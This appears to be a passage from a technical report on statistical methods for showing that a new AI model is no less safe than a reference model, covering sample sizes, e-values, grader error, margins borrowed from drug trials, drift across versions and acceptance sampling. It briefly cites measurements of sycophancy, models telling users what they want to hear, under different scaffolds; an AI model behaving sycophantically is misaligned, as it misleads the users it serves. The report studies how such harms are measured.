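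For TOST the calculation changes, because D can now be either too high or too low. The permitted 20% chance of failure splits into 10% at each end, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and gives n ≈ 8.56 × p / m². In the example, this requires 2,998 questions instead of 2,164. The formula is adapted to paired questions from the one in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) for a true difference of zero. Lakens's formula is an approximation, but in the paper's table it matches the full calculation exactly at the largest sample sizes. For small samples, *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* derives the power numerically.

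The evaluator of the 520 questions could report the 2.7 points instead of a pass or a failure. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that this should be the normal practice. They write that a fixed margin is hard to justify, and that people with different decisions to make can all use a statement that the worsening is below 2.7 points with 95% confidence. They also discuss critics, who object that a result always passes a margin taken from its own data, so nothing has been tested. The critics have a point about release decisions, since a developer who could choose the margin afterwards would never fail. But a regulator that has set its own limit loses nothing by seeing the 2.7 points, and learns more from that figure than from "not equivalent at 2 points".

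### Discordance in 1,707 real comparisons

All these formulas require a value for discordance, which few published evaluations report. Singh, whose August 2026 audit found equivalence claims without margins, also collected the most extensive measurements of discordance, using public records of how compressed models and their originals answered individual benchmark questions. After excluding runs in which the two models received different prompts, Singh had 1,707 paired comparisons of models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

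The median discordance was 12%, about five times the median net difference in accuracy of 2.2 points, because gains and losses cancel in the net difference. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 that the original had answered correctly and gained 34 others, so accuracy was unchanged.

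The table shows how many questions some common benchmarks would need at a margin of 2 points, with a 5% false acceptance rate and 80% power if the models are truly equal. The figures in the equivalence column come from applying Lakens's formula to Singh's discordance rates.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Non-inferiority | Equivalence (TOST) | Non-inferiority, if the pairing is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
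| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 | 7,722 |

A benchmark's difficulty does not predict how many questions it needs. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many, because the models disagree on fewer of its questions.

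Singh presents the numbers in the non-inferiority column as requirements for TOST, which appears to be a mistake. Appendix E.1 explains why the one-sided value of 1.645 is right for the 5% error rate but gives no reason for keeping 0.842 for the power, a value that assumes D can fail the test at only one end. With 2,164 questions, a two-sided test of two equally good models would succeed 60% of the time, not 80%. Singh's figure of 2,730 mathematics problems for comparing two nearly tied compressed models should likewise be about 3,780. For one-sided claims, which are the usual ones in safety, Singh's numbers are correct.

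Most of the evaluations in the collection were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Among 1,398 comparisons of older models, mostly compressed by volunteers, 5% passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, 27% showed a significant difference, and about 69% did neither. The other 309 comparisons came after compression had improved. Their median discordance was only 4.8%, but 78% were still inconclusive.

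For the audit, Singh collected 17 claims of equivalence from research papers, official model descriptions and software documentation, and excluded one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. Ten of the remaining 16 claims used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always the measured result, not a limit set beforehand. None of the claims came with question-by-question answers for the tasks it covered, so no outsider could repeat the paired comparison.

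The audit found fewer problems with the size of the tests. Eleven claims gave enough information to calculate how many questions they needed, and ten of them had enough for a 2-point margin. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. It used 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, though that shortfall disappears if the true discordance was slightly below Singh's estimate. The two-sided formula would make the shortfall larger, but at the estimated discordance rates the other ten claims would still have enough questions. Supplying the missing margins and answers would have taken far less effort than more testing.

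Singh also compared GPTQ with another method, AWQ. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different samples, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method did better depended on the sample. More benchmark questions would not have removed this variation, because it arose when the models were compressed. Someone claiming that a method of producing models is safe, and not just one finished model, therefore has to repeat the production as well as the test.

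Singh's rates measure accuracy, not harm, and compare compressed models with their originals. Two generations of a model probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so an evaluator who used these rates for a new generation would probably ask too few questions. Singh also warns against applying them to other benchmarks. A short pilot run of both models on the safety test would give a better figure.

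### Comparing protocols: the model is the unit

The formulas above treat each question as one observation. This is right for a claim about two particular models, but usually wrong for the claim that a short test can replace the full one, because that claim is about models nobody has tested yet.

Krishnamachari describes the underlying error, pseudoreplication, with an example from computer networks. A researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run has observed one experimental unit a million times, not run a million independent experiments. Similarly, a developer who tries a short test on ten models, with 2,000 questions each, has 20,000 answers but only ten observations of whether the short test works.

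Suppose ten models fail the full test and the short test catches all ten. A short test that misses 26% of failing models would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. If the short test had caught only nine, the bound would be 39%. To bring the bound below 5%, the developer would need 59 failing models, and the short test would have to catch all of them.

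Models that pass the full test show how often the short test raises false alarms, but only models that fail the full test can show how often the short test misses a danger. Ten checkpoints from a single training run also provide much less evidence than ten separate models, because whatever makes the short test work on one checkpoint probably makes it work on the others. Failing models are scarce, so their number is a much tighter constraint than the number of questions.

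Scores raise a similar problem. An evaluator can take the difference between the short and full scores for each model and run TOST on those differences. If ten models have an average difference of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 90% interval for the average runs from −0.9 to +0.9 points, and the short test passes at a margin of 1 point. But this result applies only to the average across models. For the next single model, the 90% prediction interval from the same data runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points. Drug statisticians distinguish average equivalence from individual equivalence for this reason, and a release decision about one model requires individual equivalence.

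An evaluator can avoid depending on other models by drawing the questions at random from the full test, separately for every new model. Ordinary sampling theory then limits the difference between the model's scores on the short and full tests, whatever the model is like. Designers of most short tests instead select the questions that best reproduced the scores of past models. This allows far fewer questions but makes the result depend on new models resembling the old ones.

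### The European criterion in statistical form

For a model to count as similarly safe or safer under the European Code, Appendix 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows no benchmark score to exceed the reference model's by more than a "negligible margin of error". For K benchmarks, with Δₖ as the new model's true score on benchmark k minus the reference model's, and mₖ as the margin, the natural translation is

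H₀: Δₖ ≥ mₖ for at least one benchmark, against H₁: Δₖ < mₖ for all of them

The company runs a separate non-inferiority test on each benchmark and may treat the model as similarly safe only if all K tests succeed.

Researchers who run many tests normally have to make each one stricter, because the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. That correction is unnecessary here because the new model must pass the test on every benchmark. If the model is too capable, it exceeds the margin on at least one benchmark. It would pass the test on that benchmark at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the others as well cannot raise that probability. TOST needs no correction for the same reason.

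This protection lowers overall power, so honest developers are less likely to pass. If a new model is exactly as capable as its reference and each of ten benchmarks has 80% power, the model passes all ten only 11% of the time, assuming independent results. To restore 80% power overall, each benchmark needs 98% power, which takes a little over twice as many questions (about 4,680 instead of 2,164 in the running example). The loss is smaller when benchmarks are related, because their results tend to rise and fall together. A company can also reduce the loss by choosing a few good benchmarks, but it would then have fewer chances to notice a dangerous ability.

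"Margin of error" could also mean the uncertainty due to sampling, as it does in opinion polls. A new model would then qualify if its score was not significantly higher than the reference model's, which would make it easier to qualify with a small, noisy test. With 14% discordance, a model could score 6 points higher and still qualify on a test of 100 questions, but only 1.3 points higher on a test of 2,164.

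Two parts of the Code's text count against this reading. The margin has to be "negligible", and 6 points is hardly negligible. The Code also requires a safety margin, s, for measurement error. The natural rule is then D + s ≤ m, which is exactly the non-inferiority rule if s is set at 1.645 × SE. A noisier test then needs a wider safety margin and is harder to pass. The tolerance m cannot be zero, because a new model would then have to score significantly lower than its reference, and an equally capable one would qualify only 5% of the time. The Code permits disregarding minor increases in ability, so m can be positive.

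### Stopping early with e-values

A fixed sample size can waste questions, because a few hundred may be enough to tell that a new model is clearly safer. But an evaluator who runs an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first favourable result gives a dangerous model many chances to pass by luck. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the decision to stop depends on the data.

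An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money an evaluator has after starting with one dollar and betting, question by question, against the hypothesis that the new model is unacceptably worse. The odds are set so that no betting strategy makes money on average if this hypothesis is true, so ending with a large sum is evidence that it is false.

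For a paired test with a margin of 2 points, the evaluator can multiply the current amount after each question by

1 + λ × (m − d)

where d is 1 if only the new model gave a harmful answer, −1 if only the reference model did, and 0 otherwise. The stake λ is a number that the evaluator chooses before seeing the answer. With λ = 1/7, a question on which only the reference model fails multiplies the money by about 1.146, one on which only the new model fails multiplies it by 0.86, and agreement multiplies it by 1.003. If the new model really is 2 points worse, these factors average exactly 1.

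According to Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. The evaluator can therefore check the amount after every question and accept the new model as soon as it reaches 20 dollars, and the risk of false acceptance is still at most 5%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) connects this method to the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For two precisely specified hypotheses, the two are the same, except that the newer method has no lower limit at which the evaluator gives up.

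With the stake of 1/7 and 14% discordance, the money takes an average of about 2,100 questions to reach 20 if the models are equally safe, only slightly fewer than the 2,164 in a fixed test. If the new model is 2 points safer, the average falls to about 700. Early stopping saves the most questions when the answer is obvious, and the evaluator does not need to know beforehand whether it will be.

The procedure needs the questions in random order, since a developer could otherwise put the easy ones first. It also needs a limit on how long the test can run. If the evidence has not reached 20 by that limit, the new model has not passed and should go on to the full test, but this result does not prove that the model is dangerous.

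E-values are also easy to combine. Koobs and Koning, who developed e-value versions of non-inferiority tests and TOST, note that multiplying two independent e-values gives another valid e-value. If the company's own test ended with an e-value of 5 and an outside evaluator's test on different questions ended with 4, the combined e-value would be 20.

Researchers have only begun to use these methods on language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon several betting methods stop in five simulated settings. Singh registered a plan for sequential equivalence tests of compressed models but has not yet run them.

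### Clustered questions and unreliable graders

Every calculation so far has assumed that the questions are independent and the grades correct. Safety tests often violate both assumptions.

Benchmarks often contain groups of similar questions, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the size of a group and r is the correlation within a group between the differences on individual questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,164 questions provide as much information as about 1,140 unrelated ones, and the evaluator would need about 4,100 to keep the planned power. When the correlation is unknown, Krishnamachari recommends either reducing each group to a single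 number before the analysis or resampling whole groups.

Grading errors can be much larger than the differences being measured. In *MisconceptDialogue*, an AI judge and a strict matching rule assessed the same 2,250 dialogues and disagreed on 1,016 of them. The judge passed 949 that the rule failed, and the success rate was 39 points higher under the judge. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same model-written text raised the model's measured accuracy from 23% to 57%.

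Using one grader for both models removes part of the problem, but the remaining error favours the new model. If a judge recognises 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, every true difference shrinks by a quarter. A new model that is 2.4 points worse appears 1.8 points worse, and with enough questions it will pass at a margin of 2 points. Ignoring such errors is cautious when a researcher claims a difference from an ordinary significance test, because they make one harder to establish, but in a non-inferiority test they make it easier to accept a model that is too dangerous.

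Paying experts to regrade only the discordant questions would be inexpensive, since the running example has only about 300 of them. It would miss cases where the judge overlooks a harmful answer from the new model and the reference model behaved well, because the two models then appear to agree. The experts would therefore also have to check a random sample of the questions on which the judge gave both models the same grade.

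## How large a difference may be tolerated

Statistics can show that a difference is below 2 percentage points, but not whether 2 points is acceptable. Drug regulators have a procedure for deciding that. AI researchers mostly pick a round number, for reasons that seldom concern harm.

### How drug trials set the margin

A company normally shows that a new drug works by comparing it with a placebo. If an effective treatment for a deadly disease already exists, giving patients a placebo is unethical, so the company compares the new drug with the established one and tries to show that it is not worse by more than a small margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) divides the choice of margin into two steps.

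The company first estimates from past trials how much better the established drug is than a placebo. To be cautious, it uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which the FDA calls M1. A new drug that falls short of the established one by M1 may be no better than a placebo. The second step is a medical judgement about how much of the established drug's benefit patients could acceptably lose. This amount, M2, is the margin for the trial, and it cannot exceed M1.

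One of the FDA's examples concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials, the established drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The evaluators decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, so they set M2 at 1.05 points. A trial of the new drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved it.

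The FDA is strict about M1 but may still accept a drug whose trial narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of more than 52% of the benefit instead of 50%. It expects a smaller M2 when treatment failure is irreversible and allows a larger one when the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. Heart trials usually require the new drug to keep half of the benefit, partly because a stricter rule would make the trials too large. Drug companies complained that the draft guidance defined M2 vaguely and subjectively. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version gave no new definition.

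The guidance covers only a drug's effectiveness, not its safety, so it applies to AI only by analogy, and the analogy fails for the rule of keeping half the benefit. The nearest thing to a placebo is a model without its safeguards. Suppose such a model gives harmful answers to 41% of test prompts, and the reference model, with safeguards, to 1%. The safeguards then reduce the rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points. A new model that kept half of that benefit would give harmful answers to 21% of prompts, and one that kept 95% would still give them to 3%, triple the reference model's rate.

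The analogy works better for comparing a short test with a full one. No testing corresponds to the placebo, and the benefit of the full test is the serious weaknesses it finds. If the full test finds 50 and the short test has to find at least 90% of them, the short test may miss up to five. People can discuss whether missing five is acceptable more easily than they can discuss a difference in scores.

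### Could the test have found a difference?

Two drugs can perform equally because both work or because neither does. A non-inferiority trial therefore needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a specified size if there is one. Safety tests can also lack this ability. If a judge program fails to recognise harmful answers, both models score zero, so the difference is zero and the new model passes at any margin. The same happens if the test uses jailbreaks so old that every recent model refuses them. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the false result look more precise.

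*Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, points out that these trials have no internal check on assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. European regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where possible, but this is often unethical. AI evaluators rarely face that ethical problem, because they can test a deliberately weakened model in isolation. They could fine-tune a copy of the reference model until it was worse by slightly more than the margin, and trust the comparison only if the test rejected that copy. A copy that complied with every harmful request would be a poor choice, since even a crude test would reject it.

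*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly tested whether model setups for turning written rules into workflows were equivalent to the stronger GPT-5.2. On the same 635 rules and with the same 5-point margin, one setup passed, while another, built on the older GPT-4.1, failed and would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass.

Like grading errors, a carelessly run non-inferiority trial can make an inferior treatment look acceptable. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the probability of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from the nominal 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A similar problem can arise when a provider sends requests to the wrong model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* excluded 2,000 results meant for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead. If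 a provider sent some of a new model's prompts to the reference model, the two would look more alike than they are.

### Does the old result still hold?

Drug trials also assume constancy, meaning that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. This assumption can fail even if the drug stays the same. Researchers showed that heart-failure drugs called ACE inhibitors save lives. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and the FDA says it is unknown whether the old effect would still be present.

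An AI developer can check part of this assumption directly by retesting the reference model alongside the new one, with current prompts, attacks and judges. This is an advantage over drug trials, but only if the developer keeps the old model available and does not reuse its earlier score.

Testing the reference model again cannot show whether its risks are still acceptable. A harm rate that was tolerable in a chatbot with a million users may be too high with a hundred million, or once the model can send emails and run programs.

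The difference between two models can also change with the scaffold, the software around them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a scaffold that splits each task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points on the same questions. Two models with equal scores on their own could therefore be more than 35 points apart in such a scaffold, so evaluators should compare models in the form people will use.

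### The margins AI researchers have chosen

Several studies base the margin on how finely a benchmark can distinguish models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it distinguished were 30 to 48 points apart, and also reported results at 3 and 7 points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, compared models' performance on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of 10 points, the tolerance they had used to define the puzzles' difficulty levels. This approach makes sense for measuring ability, where a difference too small to affect a ranking may not matter, but less sense for safety, because the harm from a given difference is the same however coarse the benchmark is.

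A margin can also be too wide for the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested an explanation that predicted an effect of at least 5 points, and used a margin of 5 points. An effect just below 5 points would pass as equivalent even though it was almost as large as predicted. The paper acknowledges this problem and relies more on another result, a difference of 0.9 points.

Researchers sometimes choose the margin after seeing the results. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of changing how often models use tools unsafely. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were known. All five comparisons passed at that margin, but one would have failed at 5 points. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

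*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used a 3-point margin to test whether a common way of speeding up models makes them less safe. In this method, a small model drafts the text and a larger one checks it. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed, and the other two were exact ties at the top of the scale, where the formula for the interval does not work. Kadadekar also required a standardised measure of the difference to stay below 0.1, but set this limit at about four times the largest value observed in the same data. Kadadekar calls this circularity "a real methodological weakness", though the result also holds at the conventional limit of 0.2.

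*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives a reason for its margin that is closer to what a regulator would need. It set the margin of 2 percentage points in advance, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The table shows how three scaffolds changed the share of answers scored as safe, in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Reasoning and tools (ReAct) | Second agent criticises the answer | Task split into parts (map-reduce) |
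|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31) | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70) | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | +0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29) | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28) | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

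Only four of the 12 intervals lie entirely within 2 points of zero, as equivalence at a 2-point margin requires. One comparison would pass with a margin of 1 point, five with 3 points and six with 5. If the claim is non-inferiority instead of equivalence, eight of the 12 pass at 2 points.

Averaging scores across benchmarks hides more than the choice of margin does. The scaffold with a critic lowered the average score on the four benchmarks by only 0.8 points and passed as equivalent, although it lowered the social bias score by 7.55 points. Better results on truthfulness and sycophancy made up for most of that loss. A margin on the average therefore lets a developer offset an increase in one kind of harm with a reduction in another.

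### Deriving a margin from harm

Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 1% of real requests of the kind the test covers. A 2-point margin allows a new model to reach 3%, which triples the rate and adds 20,000 harmful answers per million such requests. Few people would call that negligible, though 2 points is among the strictest margins in the studies above.

It is better to start from the harm. If people are willing to tolerate H additional harmful answers among N relevant requests, the margin is

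m = H / N

If the developer tolerates 500 additional harmful answers per million requests, m is 0.05 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the difference between the models is the same on test prompts as on real requests. Test prompts are often much harder, so the developer also needs to estimate how the difference on test prompts relates to the difference on real requests.

Such a small margin requires a very large test. If the two models disagree on 1% of the prompts, the formula for a paired non-inferiority test gives about 155 prompts for a margin of 2 percentage points and about 247,000 for a margin of 0.05 percentage points. Developers may therefore be tempted to widen the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of drug trials, notes that drug companies may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of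 very large trials. A developer who cannot test 247,000 prompts has not shown that the new model is safe enough, and cannot show it by widening the margin.

A margin can also be relative, limiting the ratio of the two harm rates instead of the difference. This can be better when the underlying rate changes, as in the FDA's heart-attack example. Mortality in the placebo groups was falling, so streptokinase would prevent fewer deaths even if it still prevented the same proportion. The evaluators therefore used ratios for a later drug, tenecteplase. The established drug reduced mortality by at least 22%, and tenecteplase had to keep at least half of that, an 11% reduction. The limit was 0.89 / 0.78, or about 1.14 times the mortality under the established drug. The trial's upper bound for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

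Absolute margins become too lenient as models get safer. A margin of 2 percentage points lets a harm rate of 10% rise by a fifth, but it lets a rate of 0.1% rise to 21 times its original level. Limiting the ratio of the new model's harm rate to the reference model's to 1.14 avoids this. It allows a rise from 1% to 1.14%, or 1,400 additional harmful answers per million requests. But the same ratio is too lenient when the reference model's harm rate is high, allowing 28,000 more at a rate of 20%. It is also useless if the reference model gave no harmful answers in the test, because any multiple of zero is zero. An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by requiring the new model to meet both limits, and relying on the absolute one when the reference model's harm rate is too low to measure.

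Margins should also depend on severity, as the FDA's stricter treatment of irreversible outcomes suggests. This table uses invented numbers to show how quickly the requirements diverge. The last column again assumes that the models disagree on 1% of prompts.

| Kind of harmful answer | Relevant requests per month | Additional harmful answers tolerated | Margin (percentage points) | Prompts needed |
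|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and stereotypes | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | about 2,500 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05 | about 247,000 |
| Practical help with a biological weapon | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | about 6.2 million |

An ordinary benchmark is large enough for the first category but far too small for the last, and it would still be too small if the models disagreed ten times less often. For the last category, the developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

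Developers may argue for a wider margin because the new model is cheaper or more capable. The FDA accepts similar arguments for drugs, but the patient who takes a slightly less effective drug is usually the one who has fewer side effects. With AI, the developer and its customers may get the benefit while someone else suffers the harm. The benefit should also be real. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes dissolving stents (tubes that hold an artery open) that companies expected to cause fewer late blood clots. It warns that the expected advantages of such devices may not exist.

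### Drift through successive comparisons

A margin that is acceptable once may be unacceptable if developers use it repeatedly. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time. The review of heart trials raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves when companies test each generation only against the previous one. Successive versions of an AI model are a close parallel to these generations of devices.

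If each of k comparisons allows the harm rate to rise by m, the total increase can reach k × m. Starting from a harm rate of 1%, six comparisons with a margin of 0.5 percentage points could lead to a rate of 4%. With a relative margin of 1.14, the rate could reach 1% × 1.14⁶, or about 2.2%.

These are worst cases, since a model exactly at the margin passes only 5% of the time. Smaller steps pass more often. In a test with 80% power for equally safe models, a model that is worse by half the margin passes about a third of the time. If the evaluator asks four times as many questions, that model passes 80% of the time. More data makes drift easier because each step really is within the margin, and a larger test correctly passes it more often.

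The remedy is to keep a fixed point of comparison. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the established drug. An AI developer could compare each new model with the original reference model as well as with its predecessor, and set a limit on the total worsening. This becomes harder as models change, because a new model will probably disagree with a much older one on more questions, and the old test may become too easy for both. A fixed ceiling on the harm rate avoids the problem of disagreement between models, but the test may still become too easy.

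The European Code allows such a chain of "similarly safe or safer" models. If a company treats a 1-point increase in a benchmark score as negligible, the newest model could score 5 points higher than the original reference model after five comparisons. The Code does not require a direct comparison with the original, which would have stopped the chain at the second step if each increase were a full point. Since similarly safe models are exempt from outside evaluation before release, outsiders might have tested only the first model in the chain.

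The best protection against drift is that the company must still judge each model's risks acceptable and report to the AI Office, whatever its predecessor was like. This limits the risk if the company can measure it well, but much of its evidence may come from the comparison with the predecessor. Leading models also tend to improve by more than a negligible amount between generations, which disqualifies the new model from the exemption. The company must then do a full assessment, which provides a new starting point. Drift is therefore more likely across a series of minor updates or small models than across a company's most capable models.

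### The case against fixed margins

Koobs and Koning argue that the search for the right margin is often a mistake, because many quantities have no natural point at which a difference stops being negligible. They add in a plain-language account of their work that asking an expert or following a convention produces a number but cannot create a natural margin where none exists. A margin that is too wide makes the verdict weak, and one that is too narrow can require an impractical amount of data.

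Their alternative is to report the smallest margin that the data support, which lets each reader work out the consequences. With a 95% bound of 2.7 points, a company expecting a million relevant requests can plan for at most 27,000 additional harmful answers, and one expecting ten thousand can plan for at most 270. More generally, if a larger difference always means a larger loss, anyone can calculate the loss at 2.7 points and be 95% confident that the true loss is no greater.

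Readers may also want to choose the confidence level after seeing the results. With ordinary confidence intervals this invalidates the guarantee, so Koobs and Koning calculate an e-value for each possible margin. Readers can then pick any point on the resulting curve. For a chosen error level α, the supported margin is the smallest one with an e-value of at least 1/α. This guarantees that the actual probability of error, divided by the level the reader chose, averages at most 1.

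This freedom makes the bound looser. In the example of 520 questions, a tie gives an ordinary 95% bound of 2.7 points. A simple e-value tuned for the 5% level gives a bound of 4.0 points at that level, 3.1 at the 20% level and 5.1 at the 1% level. An evaluator who knows beforehand that everyone wants 95% confidence should therefore use the ordinary bound.

Koobs and Koning cite Ng (2003) among the critics of this approach. Ng argued that researchers who repeated the same experiment would confirm a margin taken from the data only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that this objection treats the bound as a test, when it should be judged by how useful it is for making decisions. They concede that a single test is enough if the consequences depend on one margin.

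A developer either releases a model or does not, and a company under commercial pressure can find reasons to accept almost any bound on the difference. If the bound is 2.7 points this time, 2.7 will seem reasonable, and next time perhaps 3.4 will. A margin fixed in advance may be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders can see whether the developer kept to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence.

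Developers can use the fixed margin to decide and also publish the bound. The workflow study did this. One comparison failed at the chosen margin of 5 points, and the paper reported that it would have passed at 7. Publishing the bounds would also help regulators watch for drift. If three successive models pass at a margin of 1 point, a regulator knows only that the total worsening is probably below 3 points. If the published bounds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, the regulator can be at least 85% confident that the total is at most 1.2 points, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

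## Testing only some versions, or only on set dates

A margin protects the public only from versions that someone tests. A developer that updates its model every week can rarely run a full test each time, so it skips some versions or tests only on set dates. Manufacturers cannot inspect everything they make either, and their rules for inspecting less go back to the 1940s.

### Deciding about a batch from a sample

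The US military first used acceptance sampling on bullets during the Second World War, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Inspectors instead tested a random sample from each lot, or batch, and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

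The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan by two numbers: the sample size n, and the largest number of defective items, c, with which a lot still passes. If a share p of the items is defective, the probability of accepting the lot is

P(accept) = Σ (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

Plotted against p, this gives the operating characteristic (OC) curve. Here are some points on the curve for a sample of 100 with at most two defects:

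| Defective items in the lot | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of accepting the lot | 99% | 92% | 68% | 12% | 0.2% |

Suppose the buyer will tolerate 1% defective items but not 5%. The producer's risk, the probability of rejecting a lot that is good enough, is then 8%. The consumer's risk, the probability of accepting a bad lot, is 12%. Sampling 200 items and allowing at most five defects reduces these risks to about 2% and 6%.

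For an AI model, the lot is a version, the items are its answers to test prompts, and the defects are harmful answers. The consumer's risk is the risk of false acceptance, and the producer's risk is the probability that an acceptable version fails.

### How a good record earns less inspection

The international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds rules for changing the amount of inspection as results come in. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts them as follows.

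| Current level | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five lots fail | Inspection stops |
| Normal | A running score for good results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails | Normal |

A producer needs a long run of good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot. ISO makes tightened inspection automatic, to protect the consumer, but lets the responsible authority decide whether to offer reduced inspection as an incentive.

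The 2026 edition added skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip some lots entirely. An older standard, ISO (2005), had described this for high-quality products from suppliers with effective quality controls. Harold Dodge introduced the idea in 1955, according to Perry's *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In his SkSP-2 plan, inspectors check every lot until i lots in a row have passed. They then check a random fraction f of lots, and return to checking every lot after the first failure.

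US rules for inspecting food containers work similarly. After ten good lots in a row, inspectors check only half of the lots, and after ten more good lots they check a quarter, according to LegalFix's *Sampling and inspection procedures*. If any lot fails, they go back to checking every lot. Inspectors must choose the lots strictly at random. FindLaw's *Sampling and inspection procedures* rules out taking every fourth lot, which a producer could predict. Under a related scheme that uses smaller samples, inspectors also return to normal inspection when production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed, according to LegalFix.

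Ten passes would be weak evidence for a safety decision. If a test catches 80% of faulty versions, ten passes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 32% of versions being faulty.

In *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, Boarnet and Powell (2025) simulated skip-lot plans for an army ammunition plant. When quality was stable and every lot was acceptable, SkSP-2 (with i = 6 and f = 0.1) cut testing by 87%. When quality was acceptable on average but bad lots appeared erratically, it cut testing by 70%, but the share of bad lots accepted rose from 30% to 80%.

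That second result is almost exactly what skipping lots at random would produce. Testing every lot caught 70% of the bad ones, so testing a random 30% of lots should catch 70% of 30%, or 21%, of the bad lots and accept the other 79%. The record of earlier passes was therefore almost no use for deciding which lots to skip.

When quality drifted gradually, recent results did predict the next ones. SkSP-2 then saved 37% of the tests, and the share of bad lots accepted rose only from 16% to 20%. Boarnet and Powell also tried their own method, which estimates current quality from recent results and tests more often when the estimate is uncertain. At its stricter setting, it did better than SkSP-2 under gradual drift, but it still accepted 71% of the bad lots when they came erratically. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping any tests where a small increase in accepted bad lots could seriously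 hurt the user.
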